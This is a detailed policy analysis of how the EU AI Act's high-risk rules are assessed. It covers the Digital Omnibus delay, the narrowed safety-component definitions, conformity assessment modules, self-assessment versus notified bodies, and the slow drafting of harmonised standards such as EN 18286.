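# Assessing high-risk AI systems under the EU AI Act: the difficulties facing regulators and notified bodies

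## The case for delaying and narrowing the rules

The AI Act, a European Union law published in July 2024, sets strict requirements for high-risk AI systems. A system counts as high-risk because of its use, for instance in hiring or credit scoring, or because of its role in a regulated product such as a lift or a medical device. Before it goes on sale or into use, its provider, the company that develops it and sells it under its own name, must show through an assessment that it meets the requirements, which include an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Lawmakers left the figures and test methods to harmonised standards, which European standards organisations write at the Commission's request, and to Commission guidelines. National authorities and notified bodies (independent assessors, usually private) would then apply them. By 2025 almost every part of this arrangement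 was late, but most of the high-risk rules were still due to start applying on 2 August 2026. The case for delay is that the duties would have taken effect before the means to carry them out were ready.

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), dated 19 November, draws on consultations in which respondents reported delays in naming national authorities and assessment bodies, and a lack of standards, guidance and compliance tools. The Commission concluded that such delays could raise costs for businesses and public authorities and slow innovation. It counted 718 responses to its spring consultations, 513 to an autumn call for evidence and 106 from small firms. These totals do not show how many respondents complained about the dates for the high-risk rules, because the consultations all covered a wider package of digital laws.

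The European Parliament and the Council of the EU adopted the diagnosis almost word for word in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. In recital 2, they attribute a compliance burden "heavier than expected" to late standards and late national arrangements for governance and for assessing systems. In recital 40, they add late guidance and late common specifications, the technical rules that the Commission may write itself when standards are missing.

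If the rules had started on time, a company selling software that ranks job applicants would have had to assess its own system before any harmonised standard spelled out the requirements. It would have had to choose its own measure of accuracy and its own test for bias, which an authority in one country might have accepted and an authority in another rejected. In a country that had not yet named an authority, the company would have had nobody to ask. Once the standards appeared, it might well have had to redo the work.

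The problem is harder for manufacturers of physical products. Some EU product laws let a manufacturer skip outside assessment if it follows harmonised standards. Under the AI Act, a manufacturer whose product contains a high-risk AI system can do this only if it has also followed standards or common specifications covering all of the Act's requirements for such systems. Without them, it needs a notified body, and if no suitable one exists, it cannot lawfully sell the product, even if the product is safe.

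Laura Caroli, in *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, thinks the debate has put too much weight on standards. Standards are voluntary and a provider can show compliance in other ways, so the Act can legally apply without them. It cannot work without the enforcement structure that member states have to set up, and she thinks the more substantial delay is there. She is right about the law in general, but she underrates the problem for manufacturers, who lose a route to market when standards are missing. Her argument is also awkward for the governments that were late in naming their authorities, because they sat in the Council that granted the extra time.

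### How the new dates came about

The Commission first proposed tying the start of the rules to its own decision confirming that adequate support was available, whether standards, common specifications or guidelines. The rules would start six months after that decision for systems in Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and twelve months after it for systems in Annex I, which covers AI in products that already fall under EU product law. Even without a decision, the rules would start no later than 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I. For example, a decision on 1 February 2027 would have started the Annex III rules on 1 August 2027 and the Annex I rules on 1 February 2028. A decision after 2 June 2027 would not have changed the Annex III start date.

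This design had some merit, because the public would wait no longer than the tools required, and companies would face duties without tools only if the final date came first. But companies would have to budget for a deadline that they might learn of only six months ahead, and most of the governments that commented on the point disliked it. The Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026) collects the views of 21 member states from late February 2026. The Council presidency had already removed the trigger from the draft by then. Germany wrote that a flexible timeline risked adding complexity and prolonging uncertainty. Estonia and Ireland wanted fixed dates for the same reason.

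Germany also asked who would judge readiness, and by what criteria. If the trigger stayed, it wanted member states to have a stronger say, since their authorities would have to check the systems on the market. The worry was fair, because the Commission would have been judging whether guidelines it was late in writing were adequate. Denmark noted that the guidelines for classifying systems as high-risk had been due on 2 February 2026 and had not appeared.

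Doubts about the trigger also came from the other side of the argument. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, gave a joint opinion in January 2026. Reed Smith's *EDPB EDPS issue joint opinion on the EU Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that they asked whether a moveable deadline undermined legal certainty. SCL's *Council of the EU agrees position to streamline rules on AI* reported that the Council entered negotiations with Parliament asking for fixed dates. The final law contains fixed dates.

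The requirements for high-risk systems, and the duties of their providers and users, apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III, a delay of sixteen months, and from 2 August 2028 for Annex I, a delay of twelve. These dates are the Commission's own backstops. The dates are now certain, but the rules can no longer start early if the standards are ready early.

There were other options. Germany preferred a flat twelve-month delay for both annexes, which would have brought in the Annex III rules four months sooner than the law now does. Austria would have kept the original timetable and postponed only the power to impose penalties, so that authorities could give guidance and ask for corrections in the meantime. That would have suited the company with the hiring software, but it would have done less for the manufacturer who cannot find a notified body, since the obstacle there is the missing certificate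 rather than the fine. Both proposals are hard to reconcile with the Commission's reason for not carrying out an impact assessment, which was that there were "no policy options that could meaningfully be tested and compared".

Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI update* (2026) explains that the institutions separated the AI proposals from the rest of the digital package because of the August deadline. Finland warned its partners in February that companies needed notice well before August. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026, and the Council took its decision on 29 June. The presidents of the two institutions signed the Regulation on 8 July. The Official Journal published it on 24 July, and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

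Lobbying is at best part of the explanation for the delay. Mukherjee and Meijer (2025) of Reuters reported the Commission's proposal under a headline that attributed the delay to "Big Tech pushback". Industry was pleased, and Clancy (2026), in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*, reported relief among banks. But standards and guidelines really were lacking, even if industry benefited from pointing this out, and Estonia said it supported the postponement because they had taken longer than expected.

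### The charge that the Act demands too much

Some critics accept these arguments but think they miss the main problem. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues that the Act overregulates and that its requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding. She considers the Omnibus more cosmetic than real because moving a date does not correct the faults in the Act's design.

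Her first example is standards. They are unfinished, and she also objects that they are meant to apply horizontally, across fields as different as healthcare, law enforcement and education. A standard that works in one field may be close to meaningless in another, in which case finishing the standards will not solve the problem. Her second example is conformity assessment, the procedure that shows whether a system meets the requirements. A manufacturer has to reconcile the Act's procedure with those of other EU laws that cover the same product. The Omnibus lets one notified body handle both, but that helps only if enough bodies are competent in both fields, and she thinks such bodies are scarce.

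Raposo applies the same reasoning to regulatory sandboxes, where companies test a system under an authority's supervision. The Omnibus gives member states until August 2027 to open one. She doubts many companies will want to join. A participant that acts in good faith and keeps to the agreed plan avoids administrative fines, but it remains liable for any harm it causes and gets little beyond guidance in return.

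She also argues that rules too intricate to apply consistently do not protect fundamental rights well, and that uncertainty favours companies with the lawyers, money and time to live with it. This is her answer to those who suspect that "too much regulation" means "too much protection". Sixteen more months of uncertainty will not help a start-up that cannot tell whether it faces one assessment regime or several.

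The Verfassungsblog essay argues convincingly that the Act is hard to apply, but makes a much weaker case that it demands too much. Standards are unfinished, assessors are scarce and the borders between authorities are unclear, but these could all be true even if each duty were worth having and the EU had been slow and clumsy in supporting it. To show overregulation, a critic would have to point to particular duties and argue that their burden exceeds the protection they give. Raposo names provisions that work badly together, but no requirement for high-risk systems that she would remove.

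A more specific complaint is double regulation, since a company that builds an AI system into a machine must comply with the AI Act for the system and the EU's Machinery Regulation for the machine. In its February comments to the Council of the EU, Germany pointed out that the two laws define "safety component" and "substantial modification" differently. The same part might therefore count as a safety component under only one law, and the same software update might require a new assessment under only one. The company would need two analyses to work out its obligations, and that work would not in itself make the machine safer.

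Parliament and the Council were not consistent about whether the AI Act duplicates product law. In recital 37 of the Regulation, they maintain that the Act adds to product law "without duplicating" it, because it deals with risks specific to AI: bias, unpredictable behaviour, weak robustness, attacks by third parties and a lack of transparency. They also recall that companies are already allowed to build the Act's risk management and quality management into the systems they run under product law. In recital 42, however, they concede that applying the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation together "might lead to overlaps". The changes they made reflect this concern about overlaps more than the position in recital 37.

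### What Parliament and the Council narrowed

The first change narrows which systems count as high-risk. An AI system in a product falls under the high-risk rules if it is a safety component of that product (or is itself the product) and if EU law requires outside assessment of the product. The old definition of a safety component covered any component that fulfils a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. Parliament and the Council kept both criteria but tightened the first. A component now fulfils a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, and recital 7 makes clear that the provider determines that purpose. A new paragraph excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of things like user assistance, efficiency, convenience or quality control.

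This exemption is narrower than it looks, because under the next paragraph any system whose failure would endanger health and safety still counts as a safety component. Suppose a lift contains software that assigns cars to floors to reduce waiting times. If it fails, people wait longer, so it is not a safety component. But if the lift also has software that closes the doors a little sooner, and a fault could trap someone's arm, that software is a safety component even if the provider calls it a convenience feature. The change therefore mainly removes doubt about harmless features. The risk is that the provider makes the first judgement and may be reluctant to consider some possible failures.

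A third new paragraph covers products that need outside assessment only for reasons unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference. The need for that assessment no longer makes the AI inside them high-risk.

The Omnibus goes further for machinery, which it moves from Section A of Annex I to Section B. The AI Act's requirements apply directly to products in Section A, alongside the product law. Almost none of the Act applies directly to products in Section B, so the product law must include equivalent requirements. The Commission must therefore add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They have to reflect the Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems and its rules on quality management, logs, post-market monitoring (the provider's duty to track how a system performs in use) and reporting serious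 incidents.

A machine builder will then benefit from having one law to read instead of two, but will still need standards. Until machinery standards for AI exist, Parliament and the Council let manufacturers rely on the standards written for the AI Act, which are late. The list of what the Commission must carry over into machinery law also omits Article 26, which sets out the duties of deployers, the organisations that use a high-risk system in their work. Under the AI Act, a factory that ran a machine with high-risk AI would have had its own duties, and the Omnibus does not oblige the Commission to recreate them.

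For the products that stay in Section A, such as medical devices and lifts, the Omnibus offers a more cautious remedy. The new Article 2(13) allows limits on specific duties in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, which cover most of a provider's obligations under the Act. A duty can be limited only if the product law already gives equivalent or higher protection on the same point and the limit does not reduce the overall protection that the Act provides. The Commission, rather than companies, applies this test. By 2 August 2027 it must adopt delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation, that name the systems, the duties and the extent of each limit.

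How much this removes depends on how far product law already deals with the risks peculiar to AI. If recital 37 is right that it does not, few duties will have an equivalent in product law, and the delegated acts will be short. If they turn out long, either recital 37 was wrong or the Commission has interpreted "equivalent" broadly. A duty to keep technical documentation probably has a close match in the law on medical devices. A duty to examine training data for bias seems less likely to have one in the law on lifts, though it may also have little relevance there.

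None of these changes was in the Commission's proposal or the Council presidency's text of February 2026. In November 2025, the Commission described its amendments as technical and reasoned that they would not alter the Act's effect on fundamental rights, because they changed neither the range of regulated systems nor the requirements. That reasoning does not apply to the law that Parliament and the Council adopted in June, which changes the range of regulated systems and makes it possible to reduce the requirements.

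### What the delay costs

The most obvious objection to the delay is that people lose protection in the meantime. Until December 2027, the AI Act will not require providers of hiring and credit systems to examine their data for bias, keep logs or provide for human oversight, so people these systems turn down cannot rely on it for those safeguards. Data protection law and discrimination law still apply, but they do not impose the same set of duties. The European Commission estimated that its whole package of amendments would save between €297.2 million and €433.2 million. It counted no cost from lost protection because it assumed there would be none.

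In their press statement, the data protection authorities (EDPB and EDPS, 2026) supported the Omnibus's aim of easing practical difficulties but expressed concern about postponing the core high-risk provisions. They asked whether some obligations, such as transparency, could keep the original timetable. eucrim's *EDPB and EDPS Warn Against Weakening AI Act Safeguards* gives their reason: in such a fast-changing field, postponement could affect the protection of fundamental rights. They gained very little on timing, because the Omnibus postpones the high-risk requirements as a block.

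The EDPB and EDPS had more success on registration. The Commission had wanted to stop requiring providers to register systems in an Annex III category that the providers themselves judge not to be high-risk. The two bodies warned that this would tempt providers to claim exemptions to avoid scrutiny. The final law keeps the registration requirement but asks for less information.

The delay may leave some systems outside the rules even after it ends. A system already on the market when the rules start is exempt until its design changes significantly, unless it is meant for public authorities, so a later start date exempts more systems. Spain complained that this left these systems without effective oversight.

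A second objection is that a delay eases the pressure on those whose lateness caused the trouble. The Good Lobby, a civil society organisation, says "A delay is not a solution". The negotiations give some grounds for this worry. Germany, with Ireland's sympathy, also asked for more time to set up national supervisory structures, or at least for the Commission to wait before taking late governments to court. Denmark found that because the draft postponed the whole high-risk chapter, it also postponed the Commission's duty to publish guidelines, a deadline the Commission had already missed. Parliament and the Council rejected Germany's request and fixed the problem Denmark had found. Still, the governments and the Commission missed parts of their legal timetable and obtained a later starting date for the rules that depended on their work.

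Defenders of the delay can reply that pressure would not have produced the standards, because the people drafting them were already at work and a deadline that everybody expects to be missed puts little pressure on anyone. That argument is fair for standards, but it is a weaker defence of a government that had only to name an authority and fund it.

The hardest question for the case for delay is whether the means will be there this time. The Commission's trigger at least connected the start of the rules to the existence of the tools, up to the backstop. Fixed dates cut that connection. What remains is a timetable for the Commission, which Parliament and the Council spread over several articles:

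| Date | What falls due |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2027 | Commission guidelines on combining the AI Act with product law |
| 2 August 2027 | Delegated acts under Article 2(13) |
| 2 September 2027 | Commission guidance on post-market monitoring plans |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules start for Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules start for Annex I; new AI requirements apply in machinery law |

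Even if the Commission meets its deadlines, providers will have little time to prepare. Providers of Annex III systems will get the guidance on monitoring plans three months before they need it. The delegated acts under Article 2(13) can enter into force only after Parliament and the Council have had three months to object, and either can extend that period to six months. If the Commission uses all the time it has, a medical device maker may not know which duties still apply to it until early 2028, about six months before the rules start.

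The table gives no date for the standards. The Commission must request joint standards for AI and product law "without undue delay", and recital 40 adds that it should have the supporting measures ready in due time, but a recital explains a law and is not binding by itself. Estonia wanted Article 113, which sets the dates, to oblige the Commission to deliver standards, common specifications and guidelines before the new deadlines, but the final text of the article does not include this obligation. If the standards are late again, either the rules will start without them in December 2027, which the Omnibus was meant to prevent, or Parliament and the Council will have to change the dates a second time.

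## The case that the assessment procedures do not suit AI

Some critics think the Act's system of assessment will not work even once the standards, authorities and notified bodies are in place. The case for delay depends on it working. For AI inside products, lawmakers borrowed the assessment procedures of existing laws on products such as lifts, toys and boats, most of which they had written without AI in mind. For most other high-risk systems, they left the assessment to the provider. If those choices were wrong, a sixteen-month delay will not correct them.

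The most thorough version of this criticism is *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026), written by four specialists at the German Accreditation Body, which checks whether Germany's testing and certification bodies are competent. Writing in a personal capacity, they worked out which procedures apply to which products and then asked whether those procedures can catch the faults of AI. An accreditation body has some interest in outside assessment because it accredits the assessors, but their argument rests mostly on the text of the laws, which anyone can check. The journal accepted the article in March 2026 and published it on 17 July, a week before the Omnibus appeared. They could therefore compare the original Act only with the Commission's proposal, and parts of their verdict now need revising.

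### The procedures borrowed from product law

Providers of hiring software, credit-scoring software and nearly everything else in Annex III must use internal control, which means they assess their own systems with no outside involvement. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), the vast majority of Annex III systems will be assessed this way. However, providers of biometric systems, such as software that recognises faces in a crowd, need an Annex VII assessment, in which a notified body examines their quality management system and technical documentation. They may choose internal control instead if they have fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications.

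A provider whose AI is part of a product covered by Section A of Annex I follows the assessment procedure in the law on that product, with the AI Act's requirements added. This spares manufacturers two separate assessments of one product, which the Commission had wanted to do since its 2020 white paper.

Most product laws take their procedures from a menu that the EU adopted in 2008. It has eight modules:

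| Module | What happens | Does an outside body audit the manufacturer's quality system? |
|---|---|---|
| A | The manufacturer checks its own design and production | No |
| B | A notified body examines the design or a specimen | No |
| C | The manufacturer checks that its products match the type examined under B | No |
| D | The manufacturer runs a quality system for production | Yes, for production |
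| E | The manufacturer runs a quality system for final inspection and testing | Yes, for inspection and testing |
| F | A notified body checks finished products against the type | No |
| G | A notified body examines each individual product | No |
| H | The manufacturer runs a quality system from design to final testing | Yes, for all of it |

There are sixteen assessment modules, counting variants. Modules A1, A2, C1 and C2 add supervised tests of finished products, and under H1 a notified body also examines the design. Module B covers only the design, so a manufacturer has to combine it with a module that covers production. The laws on medical devices have their own procedures.

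Jacobs and colleagues matched 31 procedures and documentation annexes to the product categories in each law in a nine-page table. A cross means that a manufacturer may use that procedure for that product, and small numbers show which crosses belong together. If Modules B and C2 both carry a 1 and Module G carries a 2, the manufacturer can combine B with C2 or use G alone. The table is a careful reading of the law, but it doesn't show how many manufacturers use each procedure or how often the products fail afterwards.

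Every module is available for some product. A builder of certain leisure boats who follows the harmonised standards can choose from eight routes, ranging from checking everything itself to full quality assurance. Only makers of lifts and cableway installations can use Module H1, which Annex VII largely mirrors. So the assessment of a product that contains AI will usually be quite different from the one lawmakers designed for AI.

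It is also hard to know which assessment a product needs. *Self-Service or Not?* (2026), a study of how practitioners classify AI systems under the Act, concludes that the question takes detailed knowledge of each product law, far more than most practitioners can be expected to have. Specialists can make mistakes too. Jacobs and colleagues treat Module A1 as needing no third party, because a manufacturer can normally use its own accredited laboratory for the supervised tests. But a note to their own table says that the directive on leisure boats rules out in-house laboratories. Module A1 therefore seems to require a third party for boats, which affects whether the AI on board counts as high-risk.

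### What a single inspection leaves out

Their main objection is that under Modules B, C, F and G nobody from outside examines the manufacturer as an organisation. This hardly matters for a kettle, but they argue that it matters a great deal for AI, because a system that goes on learning may change after the inspection, and an opaque one may behave in ways that no inspector could have predicted. One inspection of the product is therefore inconclusive. An assessor also needs to know how the company notices and responds to unexpected behaviour, and has to return to check because the company may not follow its own written procedures.

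Suppose a company sells a safety helmet with a camera and an AI system that warns the wearer of approaching vehicles. Such protective equipment goes through Modules B and C. A notified body examines a specimen helmet, and the company then checks that later helmets match it. Under the original Act, the notified body would also have examined the AI's technical documentation and could have tested the AI. But no outsider would have checked how the company responds when wearers report that the helmet misses vehicles at dusk.

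The argument is stronger for systems that learn in use than for systems that are merely opaque. Many products contain a fixed model that changes only when the manufacturer issues an update. An assessor can test such a model thousands of times without understanding how it works. An audit of the company would not explain how the model works either, but it can show whether the company tests properly and investigates failures. This matters because the conditions of use change even when the model stays the same.

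Modules D and E are also less useful than they appear in the table. An auditor under Module D examines the quality of production, where many defects in physical goods arise. But copies of software are identical, and its faults come mostly from the data and the design. Writing about bias, Jacobs and colleagues similarly argue that a procedure that is good at finding flaws in physical production may be poor at finding threats to fundamental rights.

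### Three versions of Article 43(3)

Article 43(3), which joins the AI Act to the product procedures, has changed more than any other part of the system that Jacobs and colleagues criticise. The original version added only technical checks to the product procedure. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed adding an audit of the quality management system, which would have met Jacobs and colleagues' main objection, but it also proposed deleting the sentence that required the technical checks. They describe this as inverting the weakness, since the procedure would have gained the audit but lost the checks. Under Module H, which relies entirely on quality assurance, a notified body could then have approved a product without testing the AI in it.

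Smuha and Yeung (2024), in *The European Union's AI Act*, recall the scandal over breast implants made by the company PIP. About 40,000 women in France, and possibly ten times as many across Europe and the world, received implants filled with industrial silicone, although EU law required medical grade. A reputable German notified body had certified the implants. PIP had chosen a procedure called full quality assurance, under which the certifier audited the company's quality system and did not have to inspect the implants themselves.

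The final law requires all the elements:

| What a notified body must do | Original Act | Commission's proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit the quality management system | Only if product law requires it | Yes | Yes |
| Check the technical documentation of the AI, with tests where needed | Yes | Only if product law requires it | Yes |
| Return for continuing surveillance | Only if product law requires it | Unclear | Yes |

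The Commission had called its change a "technical correction", which is an odd description of a rule that decides whether anyone outside the company tests the system. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records a vote on 26 March to delete the recital containing that phrase, but it is back in recital 18 of the final law.

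For products in Section A that go to a notified body, the final text addresses the main criticism by requiring an assessment of both the organisation and the system, as Jacobs and colleagues had called for. The helmet company would now face an audit of its organisation, checks of the AI and repeat visits.

The fix does not cover machinery, however, so the original criticism still applies there. Several of the study's examples come from the Machinery Regulation, but Article 43(3) stopped applying to that regulation when it moved to Section B. The Commission must write equivalents of the Act's requirements into machinery law, but the Omnibus leaves the assessment procedures there unchanged. A manufacturer of a self-learning safety component can still choose Modules B and C. The notified body would have to consider the new requirements when it examined the specimen, but those modules would not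 require it to check later whether the manufacturer was still meeting them.

Medical devices remain in Section A for now but could follow. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026), an industry paper from February, calls for a separate Commission proposal to move them within Annex I, presumably to Section B. Article 43(3) would matter less for medical devices, because notified bodies already audit many manufacturers' quality systems under device law.

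A wider gap concerns manufacturers who can avoid a notified body by following harmonised standards, an option that Parliament and the Council have kept. Article 43(3) still requires an assessment of the quality management system, but it does not specify who carries it out when no notified body takes part. Presumably the manufacturer does, in which case some toys and boats would not get the outside audit that answers the criticism by Jacobs and colleagues.

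### Products that never count as high-risk

The Act classifies a safety component as high-risk if product law already requires outside assessment. Jacobs and colleagues think this is the wrong test, because lawmakers sorted products into risk classes without considering the risks that AI might add.

EU law, for example, puts sunglasses that protect against ordinary sunlight in the lowest category of protective equipment, which manufacturers assess themselves. A pair might have an AI system that adjusts the tint as the light changes. If the system failed and darkened the lenses as a driver entered a tunnel, the result could be fatal. But the category depends on the danger from the sun, so the AI would not be high-risk under the Act.

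The Act's approach is somewhat circular. In recital 64, lawmakers justify separate rules for AI in products on the ground that "sectoral law does not deal with risks specific to AI systems", yet they rely on that same sectoral law to decide which products the rules should cover. Commentators on the 2021 draft had pointed this out, including the association of Germany's TÜV inspection companies. The association's members would gain from more outside assessment, but it was right about the logic.

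One defence of the test is that it keeps the burden in proportion. Most products in low-risk classes cannot do much harm with or without AI, and where AI does make a product more dangerous, lawmakers can change the law on that product. They did this for machinery. The Machinery Regulation always requires outside assessment of safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning, which makes them high-risk under the AI Act. They remain high-risk after the regulation's move to Section B, because the Act's classification rule still applies there. The medical device rules contain similar arrangements. But the machinery provision covers only self-evolving systems, and most of the other product laws in Section A have nothing comparable. The defence works only if somebody reviews those laws one by one, which the Omnibus does not require.

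Jacobs and colleagues' most urgent complaint is about custom-made medical devices. A dangerous device normally needs outside assessment, but a custom-made one does not, unless it is an implant in the highest risk class. The AI in it is therefore not classed as high-risk, and the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including those on data, accuracy and human oversight, do not apply. They give the example of custom-made software that supports decisions on diagnosis or treatment, where a mistake could kill the patient. They believe lawmakers overlooked this case, and the Omnibus does not resolve it.

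Little medical software falls into this gap today, because a custom-made device is one that a manufacturer makes on a written prescription for a single patient. Mass-produced devices adapted to a patient do not qualify. The gap would become more important if doctors began to prescribe models built for individual patients, the sort of personalised medicine that Jacobs and colleagues have in mind. It would be easy to close now, while few companies depend on it.

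The Omnibus supports the view of Jacobs and colleagues that AI can be high-risk even in products whose manufacturers can avoid outside assessment by following standards. Read literally, the Act would not treat this AI as high-risk, because those manufacturers do not have to use a notified body. Jacobs and colleagues objected that Article 43(3) contains a rule for these manufacturers, which would be pointless if their systems were not high-risk. Parliament and the Council now refer in recital 20 to high-risk AI in products whose manufacturers rely on harmonised standards, which makes sense only if such AI can be high-risk. More systems therefore have to meet the Act's requirements than under the literal reading, though in many cases only the manufacturer will check that they do.

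The Omnibus also settles what happens when a system falls under both annexes. The provider must follow the product procedure, which will sometimes mean more scrutiny. For example, software that sorts emergency patients by urgency is an Annex III system and would normally go through internal control, but if it is also a medical device that needs third-party assessment, a notified body will assess it.

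### Self-assessment and paid assessors

The Omnibus did not change internal control for Annex III systems. Jacobs and colleagues point out that Annex VI involves no third party and requires only one assessment of the quality management system and the monitoring plans. The provider must still monitor its system in use, and an authority can step in later, but no independent assessor checks whether the monitoring happens, as a notified body would on its return visits.

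Smuha and Yeung object to the whole arrangement because it lets the provider judge which remaining risks are acceptable, although other people will bear them. Public authorities intervene only afterwards, once they have sufficient reason to think that a system presents a risk. A provider could declare that it follows a harmonised standard without having tried to, and nobody would know until an authority looked. Smuha and Yeung also describe the opposing view, that companies understand their own systems best and are in the best position to prevent harm. That may be true, but a company that knows about a risk may still have no reason to spend money on reducing it.

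Smuha and Yeung cite as evidence a comparison of toy safety by Larson and Jordan. Independent laboratories must verify toys in the United States, while manufacturers in the EU largely certify their own. Over two years, recalls were 9 to 20 times more frequent in the EU. The difference is suggestive, but it may partly reflect closer inspection by EU authorities or a greater readiness to order recalls. Figures on injuries would make the comparison more convincing. It is still directly relevant to the AI Act, because toys are among the products whose manufacturers can still assess the AI themselves.

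Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, offer a theoretical explanation of how a company can comply visibly and still do little to prevent harm. In their model, a provider decides how open to inspection its system will be and how much effort, *e*, to put into reducing harm. More openness costs money and makes it easier to catch the provider out, so it offers the minimum that its customers require. Its effort is then

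*e* = (*λF*/*k*) × (*H* + *Δ*)

up to the point where no harm remains. Here *λF* is the size of the penalties, *k* the cost of effort, *H* the exposure to evidence that the provider and the deployer produce, and *Δ* the exposure to independent audits. If deployers cannot easily switch to another supplier, they gain little from monitoring the system, so *H* falls and the provider's effort falls with it.

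In the worked example, the probability of harm is 0.6 if the provider makes no effort. With deployers locked in and no independent audits, it falls only to 0.37. Easier switching lowers it to 0.27, and adding independent audits lowers it to zero. The audits would be enough by themselves, because with the values chosen (*λF*/*k* and *Δ* both equal to 1) the formula gives the maximum useful effort whatever deployers do. These numbers are illustrative, and the model is not evidence of how providers behave under the Act. The assumption that matters is that *Δ* is exposure the provider cannot reduce.

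It is doubtful that a notified body provides that kind of exposure, because the provider chooses the body and pays it. The Act requires notified bodies to be competent, independent and impartial, but a body known to be strict may lose customers to a more lenient one. Burnat and Davidson themselves cite earlier work showing that auditors can be influenced by those they audit. Smuha and Yeung conclude from the PIP case that outside certification under EU product law can also be weak, so simply extending Annex VII to hiring and credit systems would not satisfy them.

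They also worry that auditors of quality systems may end up judging the paperwork. They cite research on palm oil plantations in Indonesia, where auditors treated the company's documents as the best evidence. Villagers who disagreed could point to landmarks and local knowledge, but the auditors counted their lack of documents as a lack of evidence. An applicant wrongly rejected by a hiring system is in much the same position, because the provider and the employer hold the records.

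This partly conflicts with the German study, in which the audit of the organisation is the missing safeguard. But Jacobs and colleagues also want tests of the system itself, and PIP's certifier did not test the product. They say little about who pays the assessor, and they find the competence requirements for assessors generally sound. Smuha and Yeung would reply that a competent assessor can still have a reason to be lenient. The final Article 43(3) addresses the gap that PIP exploited but does not change who pays the assessor.

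Lawmakers explained in *Recital 125* of the Act why they relied on self-assessment. They accepted that high-risk systems need an adequate procedure involving notified bodies. But because certifiers' experience was in product safety and AI poses different kinds of risk, they chose to limit outside assessment of systems unrelated to products, "at least in an initial phase". The natural reading is that certifiers knew too little about AI, though lawmakers do not say so outright. A body that has spent decades testing lifts may not know how to tell whether a credit score is fair, and its certificate could give people false confidence.

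This is a persuasive reason to start slowly, but it is less persuasive as a plan. Certifiers learn by carrying out assessments, and under internal control nobody will ask them to assess hiring or credit systems. The Commission can extend Annex VII to the rest of Annex III by delegated act, taking into account how well internal control has worked and whether notified bodies have the capacity. It has no deadline for deciding whether to do so, and the initial phase has not begun because the rules were postponed.

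A provider of a biometric system needs a notified body only if it has not fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications. Once these are available, it can apply them and assess itself, as can the makers of some toys and boats. Notified bodies were supposed to gain their experience with biometric systems, but the standards that the delay was meant to allow time for will reduce outside assessment. Where providers assess themselves, protection will depend on what the standards require and whether the provider has followed them.

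## Whether harmonised standards can tell assessors what to check

A harmonised standard can help an assessor by setting out what to examine and how. Once the European Commission has cited a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it has a presumption of conformity. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that public authorities then carry the burden of disproving conformity. The content of the standards therefore matters. By late October 2026, the Commission had cited only one.

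### How a standard gains legal effect

The Commission starts by issuing a standardisation request, which lists the legal requirements it wants standards to cover. For the AI Act, it sent the request to CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are national standards bodies and electrotechnical committees. They set up their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. Experts appointed by the national bodies write the drafts, and Commission officials attend as observers without a vote. Each draft then goes to a public enquiry. According to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), anyone in a member country can comment, even without belonging to the national body. The members normally vote on the revised text before CEN and CENELEC publish it.

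Publishing a standard does not by itself give it any effect under the Act. The European Commission described the remaining steps in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who handles complaints about EU institutions. The Commission assesses whether the standard meets its request and reflects the law. If satisfied, it adopts a decision that cites the standard in the Official Journal.

The Commission first requested the standards from CEN and CENELEC in May 2023, fourteen months before the final Act was published, and set a deadline of April 2025, which they missed. It revised the request in June 2025 and moved the deadline to August, but the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) records that they missed that deadline too. Two months was never a very realistic amount of time to finish an entire set of standards.

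The standard that was completed is EN 18286, on quality management systems. Its enquiry draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), is dated October 2025. The enquiry ended in January 2026, the members approved the text in June, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication on 30 July. The Commission cited it on 14 October 2026, through an implementing decision listed in Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports that the Commission announced the citation five days later. The Parliament's timeline wrongly gives October, the month of citation, as the month of publication.

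### Where the time went

Drafting was the slow stage. JTC 21 took 29 months from the request to produce an enquiry draft of EN 18286. The citation followed twelve months later, and the Commission's final assessment took about eleven weeks of that time. For risk management, logging and cybersecurity, the enquiry drafts came three years after the request. CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the catalogue entry for the cybersecurity draft, lists a due date of 27 August 2025 for a step that CEN completed on 7 May 2026.

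The explanation is partly that the drafters began before the law was final, and partly that national delegations have to reach consensus. According to 2025 slides in the register of the Council of the EU, the committee's secretariat pays "extraordinarily close attention" to consensus building. The slides also contain requests for national bodies to support newly appointed experts and to make sure that their comments are of high quality and reflect a national consensus. These requests suggest that the process was having problems.

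The drafts also had serious faults. In February 2025, two months before the first deadline, about a dozen officials from the Commission's digital department and its research centre reviewed every draft. They found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. A drafting committee cannot fix these faults with a round of editing, because if the standards overlap or leave gaps between them, changing one can mean changing several others.

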